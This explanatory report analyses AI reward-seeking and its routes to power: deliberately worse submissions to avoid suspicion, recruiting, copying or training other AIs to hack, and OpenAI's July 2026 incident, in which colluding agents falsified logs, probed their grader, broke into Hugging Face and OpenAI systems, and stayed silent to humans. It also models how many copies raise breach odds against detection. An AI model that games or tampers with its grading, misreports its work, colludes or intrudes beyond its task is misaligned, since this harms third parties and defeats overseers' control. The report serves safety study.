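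Højmark and colleagues also describe how Claude Mythos Preview obtained the correct answers to a task without authorisation, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A model that wanted only the highest possible score on that task would do this only if it expected discovery to lower its score even more.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

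If o3 became more reward-seeking during training, the type of training may matter as well as the amount. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, Teun van der Weij and colleagues present a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

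A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a model can succeed at a task either through a habit that suits only that task or by working out what the grader rewards. At the start, each habit is 100 times as common as reasoning about the grader. Training lasts 20 rounds, and each round doubles the weight of the strategies that work on its task.

If all 20 rounds use the same task, both the habit and reasoning about the grader double 20 times, so the habit stays 100 times as common. If the developers split the rounds evenly between two tasks, each task's habit doubles only 10 times. Reasoning about the grader works on both tasks, so it still doubles 20 times and ends up about 10 times as common as either habit. With four tasks, it ends up more than 300 times as common as each habit.

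*Physics of RL*, an earlier forum post, reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model. In the model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be for reward-seeking to dominate. Each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplies the variety needed by roughly the same factor.

The same arithmetic would favour any other strategy that works everywhere, including working out what the user wants and doing it. Whether training favours that strategy or reward-seeking depends on how common each one is at the start and how often the grader and the user disagree, not on variety alone. Whenever a grader rewards something the user wouldn't want, reward-seeking gets the reward and helpfulness doesn't. Better graders should therefore weaken the pressure towards reward-seeking, but they can't penalise a reward-seeking model for its motive while it does what they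 reward.

Developers can't easily avoid varied training, because they want models that can do many kinds of work.

### Wanting a score and wanting to control it

Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. The late version of o3 could have broken its promise for either reason. The difference matters for lasting power, because a model that wants approval only as a means has no reason to keep pleasing its grader once the grader can no longer affect what it cares about.

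Redwood Research describes the misconduct of current models as "still somewhat incoherent", but increasingly like a drive to do well in training and tests. That fits the experiments, in which the models pursued the score on the task in front of them. None of the experiments showed a model seeking lasting control of its reward, but they were poorly suited to revealing such behavior. The Llama and Mistral models could give themselves a perfect grade in every round and nobody tried to stop them, so they had no need to protect that ability. The o3 models worked on short tasks and had no way to influence how anyone would grade them later.

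The seven trials in which Anthropic's model hid its tampering come closest to showing that a model was trying to secure its future reward, since hiding a change can keep someone from reversing it. But the model may have been avoiding blame for a single edit. To test for the longer-term motive, researchers would have to let a model give up points now for more secure control of its reward later, and see whether it gives up more when the later period is longer.

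## How could an AI gain hacking skill by recruiting, building or training other AI?

An agent might want lasting control of its reward, or access to someone else's servers, but not be good enough at hacking to get either. If it is good at something else, such as giving instructions, writing software or running experiments, it could use that ability to gain hacking skill through other AI systems, much as a manager who can't program gets software by hiring programmers.

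An AI that recruits an existing system, builds new agents or trains a model to hack for it has to be able to tell whether the hacking worked. This is easier than judging many other kinds of expert work, because the AI can test a stolen password by logging in, whereas somebody who knows no medicine can't easily tell a good diagnosis from a bad one. But even if the password works, the AI may not know whether the server's owner noticed the intrusion, or what else the other AI did while breaking in.

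### Getting help from another AI

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of how the company uses AI to develop AI, describes agents that already delegate hours of work to other agents, so a request from another AI is not unusual. To recruit a helper, an agent needs to find a model with hacking skills, have a way to send it messages, and give it a reason to agree.

The helper might have the same goal, for instance if both agents are clearing the same queue of customer tickets. It might also mistake the request for a legitimate instruction. If the support agent asks the company's coding agent to find a way into the billing server, the coding agent may assume a manager wants a security test. The support agent could also offer something in exchange, and a fitness-seeker may agree for little in return. Or the support agent could try to persuade the helper, perhaps by arguing that the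 break-in would prevent a greater harm.

Copies of one model may have another reason to cooperate. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, suggests that an AI might partly infer another's plans if the two are exact copies. Suppose two selfish copies can each give up 2 points so that the other gains 5. Each saves 2 points by refusing, whatever the other does. But if both reason identically and reach the same answer, each gets 3 points if they help and none if they refuse.

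Real copies may not match perfectly. Let p be the chance that the other copy helps if this one does, and q the chance that it helps if this one refuses. A copy that helps can expect to do better than one that refuses if

5(p − q) > 2

so p has to be more than 40 percentage points above q. Copies with different instructions, or with different files in front of them, may fall short of that. Some decision theorists reject the reasoning altogether, because one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's.

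Salib also suggests that AI systems could prove their intentions by showing each other their code. With today's models, that would mean inferring intentions from billions of weights, which may be hard even for another AI.

Copies of a model cooperate well when people give them a common task. In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked four copies of Claude Opus 5.5 to train a small model and let them read each other's notes and results. In 104 hours, the agents fetched trained models from one another 57 times and wrote 160 versions of their shared notes. Good ideas spread through the team within hours. The researchers had authorised all of this, so the experiment is evidence that copies can work together, but not that they would collude against people. However, OpenAI's agents swapped credentials and strategies without human direction, according to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose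 dark side of machine autonomy*.

### Refusing and reporting

A helper may refuse because its developers trained it to turn down such requests, or because its goals conflict with the agent's. Salib argues that even an exact copy can be a rival. If a model's goal is to bend as much metal as possible itself, its copy will also aim to do the bending itself, and the two will compete for metal. Salib expects self-centred goals like this to be common, since training usually rewards a system only for what it does itself.

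Refusals don't offer much protection if the agent can keep asking. Suppose that 10% of the AI systems it approaches would help, 30% would report it to a person who then stops it, and the other 60% would just decline. If their answers are independent, the chance that it finds a helper before anyone reports it is

10/(10 + 30) = 25%

If only 2% would report it, the chance rises to 83%. Developers can therefore gain a lot by training models to report such requests as well as decline them. Copies of one model will probably give similar answers, though, so after several refusals, the next copy is less likely to agree than these figures suggest.

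Even a willing helper gives the agent only limited power, because the skill still belongs to the helper, which might stop work halfway through or keep a stolen password for its own purposes.

### Setting up new agents

An AI that can't persuade somebody else's agent to help could set up its own. It would need a suitable model, computers to run it on, and a scaffold, the software that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results. Anyone can download the weights of some capable models. Companies keep the weights of their strongest models on protected servers, so an AI that wanted to copy one of those models, possibly itself, might need to break in first.

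The scaffold can matter as much as the model. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents train other models, and ran some agents' models in more than one scaffold. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored about 20% in OpenAI's own scaffold but only 7.7% in an open-source one, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 17% in both. An agent that writes good software might therefore get more skill out of an existing model without changing its weights, though this may not work for every model.

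### What a hundred copies add

An agent with one working copy can run more of them if it has the computing power. Suppose each copy has a 2% chance of breaking into a particular machine, and the attempts are independent, so that one failure doesn't make another more likely. The chance that 100 copies all fail is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

However, copies of a model know the same things and tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose instead that half of all machines are beyond every copy, and that an attempt on any of the others has a 4% chance of success. One attempt on a machine picked at random still has a 2% chance. But for 100 attempts on that machine, the chance of at least one success is

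½ × (1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰) ≈ 49%

| Attempts on one machine | Every machine yields at 2% | Half never yield, the rest yield at 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 17% |
| 100 | 87% | 49% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 50% |

A test with one attempt per machine would give the same result in both cases, so developers couldn't use it to judge how dangerous a large number of copies would be.

Shared weaknesses matter less to an agent that can use almost any machine, such as one that wants computing power. If each of the 100 copies tries a different machine picked at random, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87% again. But an agent that wants to set its own reward has to get into the machine that runs its grader, and if one copy doesn't have the skill to do that, the others don't either.

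Adding a second model can help more than adding copies of the first. Suppose 50 of the 100 copies are replaced with copies of a different model. It can get into half of the machines that the first model can't, also at 4% per attempt, but into none of the machines that the first model can. The chance of getting into a given machine then rises from 49% to 65%.

More attempts also give the owner more chances to notice. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and a separate 5% chance of alerting the owner, who then closes the way in, the agent's chance of succeeding before the owner notices is at most 2/(2 + 5), or 29%. Running more copies can't raise that limit.

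### How real teams of copies perform

The four Claude agents in Zhou and colleagues' experiment thought alike, so they had the weakness in the second example. Within an hour, all four had chosen the same public collection of reasoning examples, which supplied 76–87% of the public data in each agent's first training set. They tried few alternatives later. They were good at noticing data with the wrong format or length, but rarely checked whether its answers were correct.

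The agents still did better together than any of them had alone. The best model trained by a single agent scored 61.7 on the tests the agents were working towards. The team raised this to 65.5 by combining the weights of several agents' models, and to 66.1 with more training. The comparison slightly favours the team, because the combined models came later and used more computing power.

At Anthropic, a team of AI agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, a problem that matters to any unskilled agent in charge of a skilled one. The researchers measured how much of the gap a method closed between the weak model's own score and the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If those scores were 60 and 80, for example, a method that brought the strong model to 70 would close half the gap.

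Two people closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, at a computing cost of about $18,000. They designed every experiment and shared their findings, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models. If a method like this worked at full size, an agent could get good work from a helper whose answers it couldn't check. People could use the same method to supervise AI systems more capable than they are.

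### Teaching a model a new skill

An agent could try to train a model if no available model can do the job, or if all those that can do it refuse. It would need access to a model's weights, suitable data or practice tasks, a way to score the results, a lot of computing power, and skill at AI research. *AutoTrainess* (2026), a study of agents that train models, found that smaller agent models such as Qwen3.5-35B-A3B did poorly.

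Researchers have mostly tested agents on post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. Rank and colleagues gave each agent ten hours on a single graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI, to improve a small model's score on one test. Zhou and colleagues gave their four agents far more computing power and asked them to improve six abilities at once. The two studies used different tests, so their scores aren't comparable.

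| | Rank and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | One at a time | Four working as a team |
| Computing power | 1 GPU for 10 hours | 32 GPUs for 104 hours |
| Raw model's score | 7.5 | 15.9 |
| Best score after the agents' training | 23.2 | 67.3 |
| Score of the developer's own version | 51.1 | 66.5 |

In the ten-hour study, the raw models scored 18.1 when researchers showed them a few worked examples. Much of the agents' gain may therefore have come from teaching the models how to set out an answer. The agents did better when the skill was narrow. One of them trained a small Google model to score 89% on a test of calling software functions correctly, against 67% for Google's own version. Google had built its version for general use, but an agent training a model to hack wouldn't need it to be good at everything either.

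The agents also dealt with setbacks. For instance, Claude Opus 4.5 was training the same Google model to write code when its first run timed out after almost six hours. It cut the training data from about 203,000 examples to 20,000 and started again. The Google model's score eventually rose from 0 to 37.3%.

Some agents cheated by training models on the test questions, or by downloading a finished model instead of training one. An agent that only needed a skilled helper would have good reason to download one, so it may train a model only as a last resort. Some agents also found API keys, which work like passwords for online services, and used them without permission to generate training data.

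Zhou and colleagues' result is more impressive, because their team of agents trained a version of the model that matched the developer's own. On a second set of tests that the agents didn't know about, their version scored 48.2 and the developer's scored 47.9. The project cost about $11,800, of which only $1,074 paid for running the agents themselves. The score on the first set of tests reached about 60 after $2,400, and the last six points cost about $8,000.

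Most of the money paid for 3,086 hours of GPU time, equivalent to running one GPU for more than four months. An agent working without permission would have to steal that much computing or hide its use. It would also lack the starter code, clean data, reliable scoring and technical support that the researchers provided.

Neither study measured hacking, and in both, powerful agents trained small models, so the results don't show that an agent can train a model to hack better than the agent can. That may still be possible. People have long written chess programs that play better than they do, and reinforcement learning doesn't require the trainer to know how to succeed at a task, as long as a grader can recognise success.

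### Passing on more than a skill

An agent that trains a model on its own output might also pass on its preferences. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cloud and colleagues discovered such an effect in 2025. Cloud's team told a "teacher" model to love cats and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything other than numbers and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student sometimes named the cat as its favourite animal, even though it had seen only numbers from the teacher.

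If goals spread in the same way, an agent could train helpers that shared its aims, and anyone who inspected the training data would find nothing suspicious. But Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. They trained models with LoRA, which saves computing resources by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. The preference spread best when the add-on was neither too small nor too large, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

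The effect also depended on the instructions at the start of a conversation. The researchers trained one student on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, with an instruction that called the student ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers when tested with the same instruction, but in only 0.9% when the instruction called it Qwen, its real name.

These results cover only open models. Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service works, so Nief and colleagues couldn't examine the effect there in the same detail. A liking for wolves is also much simpler than a plan to gain power. For now, an agent would be unwise to rely on this effect to produce a loyal helper.

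### How much AI research AI already does

An agent inside an AI company could train another AI much more easily, because the computers, data and code are already there and using them may be its job. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its systems. In one regular test, Anthropic asks a model to speed up the code that trains a small AI. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

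Claude is less good at choosing what to work on. Anthropic still sees a large gap between Claude and people in this skill, though the gap may be narrowing. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone off course and asked models what they would have done next. A separate Claude model, which could see how each session had turned out, preferred the suggestion of Anthropic's best model to the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher chose badly, so this doesn't mean that the model has better judgement than researchers in general.

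At Google DeepMind, AI systems help scientists design, train and debug successor systems, a process called recursive self-improvement. In November 2026, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called this a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). People are still closely involved. Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, reports that AI made 91.3% of the lab's code changes as of September, but that only 11.9% of requests to merge new code were fully autonomous, with fewer than three rounds of human instruction.

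The commentary also points to Amdahl's law, a rule about how far speeding up one part of a job can speed up the whole. If a share f of the work becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes

1/((1 − f) + f/s)

times faster. If AI does 90% of the work ten times faster, the whole job goes only about 5.3 times faster, and even instant work on that share couldn't make it more than ten times faster. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the agents were active for about 9% of the time and spent most of the rest waiting for training and tests to finish. Had they done their own part instantly, the project would have been only about 9% shorter. To go much faster, an agent needs more computing power or experiments that take less time.

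A company can also limit what its newest model does. According to Huxiu, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed on 30 November that the US Congress require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a newly trained breakthrough model to develop the next one.

### Would an AI want a stronger successor?

An agent able to train a more capable AI may have reason not to. Many writers on AI risk assume that it would, and *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* argues that AI systems able to improve themselves probably will, because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal. Salib, a law professor, replies that a stronger AI could threaten the AI that built it for the same reasons it could threaten people. The builder would face its own alignment problem, which is how to get the new AI to pursue the builder's goals.

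Salib imagines a paperclip-making AI that builds a more capable AI to collect steel. The new AI starts taking apart the first AI's hardware and defends itself when the first AI tries to stop it. The first AI could instead tell the new one to make paperclips too, but if each gets credit only for its own paperclips, the first AI would have to compete for metal with a more capable rival.

The first AI might try to avoid this by having a single score count for both AIs, but the successor might still learn to want something else. Suppose people rewarded the first AI for making paperclips, and it came to value bending metal. The successor discovers that casting paperclips in moulds is quicker, and comes to value casting. It makes more paperclips, but the first AI considers the metal wasted because it isn't bent. To pass on its actual values, the first AI would have to find them in its own weights,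 which Salib expects to be about as hard for an AI as for people.

Whether an AI would hold back from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: seeing the danger, improving itself, and making an improved version share its goals. Salib considers this order the most likely, because seeing the danger seems to be part of what an AI needs to improve itself, and there are more ways to build a capable AI than a capable and loyal one. An AI would then understand the risk before it could remove it. Salib therefore predicted in 2024 that progress would level off at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

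Competition could still push AI systems to improve themselves, as it pushes companies. Salib thinks AI systems might agree to stop more easily than people could, since there would be few of them at first. They might even sabotage human research on AI, because a better model would endanger them and make them obsolete.

Critics reply that many improvements don't require a new mind. An AI could run on faster processors, or make copies that it deletes after each task. Salib accepts that some improvements carry less risk but expects them to bring smaller gains. Critics also object that an AI that learned to build loyal successors would be loyal to its own goals, which might not be good for people. Some add that simple goals may be easier to pass on, so a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips might improve itself sooner than one with humane values, though others doubt that simplicity would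 make much difference.

An AI might also knowingly risk building a disloyal successor. Suppose its present position is worth 10 to it, a loyal successor would be worth 100, and a disloyal one nothing. It gains on average by building the successor if the chance of loyalty is above 10%. If people are about to replace it, so that its present position is worth only 1, a chance above 1% is enough. An AI that cares only about its reward on the current task has even less reason to hold back, because a successor that takes over next month doesn't reduce that reward.

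Today's models help develop their successors, and the caution that Salib predicted hasn't stopped them. But they do so on people's instructions, so this doesn't show what they would choose for themselves. The agents in Zhou and colleagues' experiment also took little risk, because the model they trained was very small.

An agent that wants only a hacking tool could avoid most of the problem in the same way. A small model that only finds software flaws is unlikely to act against its maker. Salib, whose conclusion is about general self-improvement, agrees that an AI might hack without it.

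## What happened when OpenAI's agents tried to fool their grader in July 2026?

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents a hacking test that included impossible tasks. About 1,200 of the agents found a way to contact one another that OpenAI had not intended, and worked together to fool the program that would grade them. About 700 of those helped attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents therefore tried all three routes at once: tampering with their own grader, breaking into other machines and recruiting other AI systems.

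Most of what the public knows comes from two reports published on 26 August, one by OpenAI and one by outside investigators. The outside report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes what the agents did and how they reasoned. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research.

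### A test that many agents could not pass

*OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) describes the test, ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks based on real flaws in widely used software. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to extract a hidden piece of text, which it submits as its answer. The agents were told in the instructions that they would fail if they used any other method.

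Some of the flaws aren't serious enough to reveal the text. ExploitGym's developers estimate that this makes 30–40% of the tasks unintentionally impossible. OpenAI found that no model had produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Either the developers' estimate is too high, or models have sometimes found the right answer to an impossible task by a forbidden method.

The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. If that figure counts each task once, the agents discussed at most about 15 of the other 700, and an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the others.

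About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and to work well with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet, but it gave some of them enough computing budget to work for days. The longer OpenAI let an agent reason, the more likely the agent was to end up in contact with the others.

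### A cheat that would have worked

On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a request for help where other agents could find it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted almost 1,200 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

Within an hour of the first message, one agent suggested a way to work out the right answer to any task without attacking the program. Another agent, whose task was possible, solved it properly and confirmed that the method gave the same answer. As Cotra explained in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, the agents had a cheat for every task within four hours. Using it would have been reward gaming, and it would have worked because OpenAI's grader checked only the answer.

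The agents didn't know this. They had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a second check would review their actions and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. OpenAI had never set up such a check. Agents that had already seen the answer described themselves as "poisoned", because they expected the check to find this in their records and fail them even if they later solved the task properly.

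The agents spent days trying to deceive a check that didn't exist, which made sense given their belief that it did. Suppose an agent is 90% sure that the check exists. If it submits its answer now, it has a 10% chance of passing. If it has several days left and gets no bonus for finishing early, it can look for a way past the check and still submit the same answer at the end. In effect, its discount factor is 1 until its budget runs out, so delay doesn't reduce its expected reward.

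### How the agents divided the work

About ten hours after the first message, an agent arrived with the same impossible task as the agent that had asked for help, but a much larger budget. The first agent gave it notes on everything the group had found. The new agent became the main coordinator and assigned hundreds of jobs. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work from the coordinator, directly or through other agents.

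Most of this work went into three projects:

| Project | How far the agents got by 13 July |
|---|---|
| Replace the program they had to attack with an easier version | They built easier versions of many programs, but the investigators never saw a replacement succeed |
| Falsify the records of their actions | They falsified parts of some records, but apparently couldn't remove anything already there |
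| Interfere with the grading itself | They learned part of the command that started the grader |

All three were attempts at reward tampering. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents made more progress together than a single agent of similar ability probably could have, even over a long run.

The investigators found falsified entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 records, or roughly 7%. All the falsifications they found were small, obvious tests, but more careful ones would have been harder to spot. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. Both could be true if the graders and monitors used different logs from the ones OpenAI gave the investigators, but neither report explains the difference.

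The agents also developed rules for sharing equipment. An agent could ask the others to hold off, claim responsibility for a resource or veto another agent's plan. These rules often worked, but one agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody replied.

### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some experiments could only help other agents. For example, an agent could learn how the grader behaved by submitting an answer, but submitting ended its own run. In other experiments, an agent had to disable the program it was attacking. If the experiment failed, the agent would almost certainly fail its task too.

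The coordinator appointed recruiters to find volunteers, preferably agents whose budgets had nearly run out. One volunteer promised to take part, then asked for two more hours to work on its own task. It agreed to keep its promise after another agent argued that the volunteer was already poisoned and that the result could save hundreds of others. A second candidate hesitated because it had a very large budget left, but it also believed it was poisoned and concluded: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

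A simple model shows why that belief mattered. Suppose an agent has a chance p of passing if it carries on with its own task, and no chance if it takes part in an experiment. The experiment would raise the chance of passing by d for each of n other agents. If the agent values another agent's success at w times its own, it gains by taking part when

w × n × d > p

If the experiment raised 300 agents' chances of passing by one percentage point each, it would add three passes on average. To volunteer, an agent with a 2% chance of passing would need to value another agent's success at only 0.7% of its own, while one with a 50% chance would need to value it at about 17%. An agent that cares only about its own score would never volunteer unless it had no chance of passing.

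The agents' behaviour roughly fits this model. They often accepted a risk when they had little to lose and many others stood to gain, but the agent that first proposed the experiments on the grader withdrew from its own experiment because it judged that the result wasn't worth the risk to its task.

Mallen expected AIs that seek reward to be selfish and quick to report one another, so this cooperation is surprising. But OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents, and they may have cooperated because they treated messages from those agents as instructions, rather than out of concern for them.

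### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents had little interest in Hugging Face at first. On 9 July, the agent that had started the discussion noticed a restricted dataset there, with records of another model taking a similar test. It asked whether any of the other agents could get access. An agent got into several users' accounts on 10 July, and early the next morning it found a way to make Hugging Face's servers reveal private data.

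Over 90% of the 533 agents active during this period then quickly abandoned what they were doing and joined the attack. By the afternoon, about 60% of the group's messages and files were about it. OpenAI says that in under 13 hours, the agents went from running their own code on a single part of Hugging Face's system to having administrator-level access across several clusters of computers. They ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private collections of source code.

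At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process shut them down, but don't know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI found the connection on 20 July, while investigating an intrusion into its own systems.

### Were they looking for answers or for the grader?

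The investigators used an AI to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new arrivals. Most agents had several reasons:

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Access or equipment that the group could share | 66 |
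| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting or replacing the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the AI had to pick one main reason for each agent, it chose understanding the grader for about 60% and finding solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications in detail, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

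OpenAI emphasizes stolen solutions more. In its report, it says the agents were looking to cheat by finding answers online, and it describes the attack on Hugging Face as an attempt to find or steal them. Willison had given the same explanation in July, the day after OpenAI announced its part in the attack. The distinction matters because stealing an answer is reward gaming, whereas studying the grader to deceive it is preparation for tampering.

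The investigators' account fits the sequence of events better than OpenAI's. The agents already knew how to work out the right answers, so they had little need to steal them. But they thought they needed a convincing method to go with each answer, and a stolen solution might have supplied one. They also downloaded private files from a related hacking test. Elsewhere in its report, OpenAI mentions attempts to trick the grader, so the two accounts differ mainly in emphasis.

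### Did the agents know it was wrong?

Many agents recognised that they had no permission to attack Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues checked 10 to 30 records for this and found that agents often wrote that what they were doing was unintended. One noted that the attack was outside the scope of its task, then reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Ethical concerns occasionally changed what an agent did. One agent called the attack malicious and stayed out of it. Another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but kept using its illegitimate access. While the group was breaking into a company, a third agent considered emailing a researcher to ask politely for a dataset and consulted the others first. One of them vetoed the email because it would manipulate a real person, and the third agent dropped the idea.

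The investigators also searched all the roughly 1,300 records for agents that thought about warning a human. They found between three and six, and none of them warned anyone. One reasoned that reporting wasn't its task, and another that there was no user to tell. Cotra pointed out on the Dwarkesh Podcast that by then the agents had internet access and could have emailed someone.

The risk that a recruit would report the others turned out to be very small. But nearly all the agents ran on the same model and had similar instructions, so their silence is much weaker evidence than 1,300 independent decisions would be. A group with several different models might have included an agent that reported the others.

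The agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks but rarely about deceiving people. The clearest exceptions were agents that submitted malicious changes to Hugging Face with harmless-sounding descriptions.

### What training had rewarded

After the attack, OpenAI went back through the written reasoning from millions of training and test runs, and found that it had sometimes rewarded similar conduct:

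- **Copying a hidden answer.** OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward.
- **Taking control of a machine.** Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the website had no setting for this. It took full control of the computer it was working on, changed the time and was rewarded.
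- **Unauthorised contact.** OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool. In rare cases they learned to contact one another by other means, and training reinforced this too.

Cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the incident, although most of it was looking up answers on public websites or in old versions of files. In one of the runs that produced the research model, agents also tried more often to probe the surrounding computer systems. The overall rate of unauthorised contact between agents stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

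This is what one would expect if a grader checks only the result. But OpenAI does not describe a comparison model trained without these rewards, so nobody can say how much they contributed. The agents also had not practiced the whole plan in training. Cotra thinks they combined habits that training had reinforced, such as contacting one another, with a general ability to make plans. That would also explain why they cared about a test that could no longer change their weights. Developers would tend to discard an AI that made an effort only during training, because it would be useless to them.

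OpenAI had some warning. Agents in training began leaving one another messages in May, and an internal team noticed some of this activity later that month. On 27 June, security staff investigated an alert and found agents from an earlier ExploitGym run communicating in the same way, but advised that the run didn't need to stop. In early July, the agents' activity overwhelmed the internal service they were using. OpenAI rebuilt it, and tests resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the messages.

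Küsters points out in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that a model whose training data included the earlier messages then recreated the same kind of channel within two days. Fixing the flaws and deleting the messages had not removed what the model had learned.

### The break-in at OpenAI

The incident continued after the attack on Hugging Face. On 19 July, agents in OpenAI's tests gained administrator control of a cluster of the company's own research computers. In a separate run that day, agents based on a different unreleased model found material the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the internal service.

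OpenAI's security software raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. Between those times, an agent took over part of the system that ran its own test. Three minutes before the shutdown began, the agents had one task's hidden text, which OpenAI records as a solution to the intended challenge. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Cotra instead took the same timeline to mean that the agents had finally managed to replace the programs they had to attack, probably by building on the earlier group's work.

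OpenAI then removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the main research model.

### What the investigators could not check

Wijk and colleagues did not investigate the break-in at OpenAI. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked for an analysis of 7 to 13 July only. The investigators give 26 June as the official start date, but nearly all their data came from 7 July or later. Their scope also excluded the training that preceded the incident. Only OpenAI has described in detail how its training rewarded such conduct and what happened on 19 July.

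The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The records they received on their first two visits covered only about 30% of the agents' activity. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied a set that covered a little over 90%. Most of the detail about the agents' projects emerged only then.

There was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made errors they didn't notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. They saw no sign that it had lied to them, but they weren't confident they would have noticed.

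They couldn't question the main research model either, because OpenAI had encrypted it and cut off access to it. Without that model, nobody can rerun the test with different tasks or instructions to find out what caused the behaviour.

The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, though they accepted free use of its models. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, but they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies and that this affected some of their decisions about the text, but they stand by their findings.

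### Reward gaming or a warning?

In late July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described the incident as a sign of how aggressively agents may pursue the objectives people give them. OpenAI gives a similar explanation, calling the incident an outlier that resulted from "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew other agents away from their work.

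This describes the motive well. The agents were trying to pass a test, and most of what they did makes sense as a way to pass it. The claim that the circumstances were rare is less convincing. At least a fifth of the tasks had never been solved, and agents had started improvised discussions in May and June as well as July. One of the first messages in May came from an agent whose task required a protein database that it couldn't reach. Cotra therefore suspects it mattered more that the tasks were impossible than that they involved hacking.

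Küsters accepts that reward gaming explains the motive but says it doesn't explain what followed. Separate test runs became a coordinated group, the group's way of communicating returned after OpenAI had removed it, and the monitoring system didn't detect any of this.

Cotra goes further and considers the incident a warning of how people could lose control of AI. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Cotra compared it with known cheating by earlier models, which usually took minutes or hours and involved one agent. OpenAI's agents worked for days on projects that might have needed weeks. They also gathered access and knowledge without knowing exactly how they would use them, and took risks for one another.

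The incident was less dangerous because the agents gave very little thought to humans, they couldn't launch more agents, and those that broke into OpenAI's cluster on 19 July were so conspicuous that staff soon shut them down. Cotra doubts that later agents will think so little about humans. These agents planned to deceive an automated check because they had read about one. If they had read that people would review their work, they might have tried just as hard to deceive people. The same models can hold long, perceptive conversations with users, so they can think about what humans will notice.

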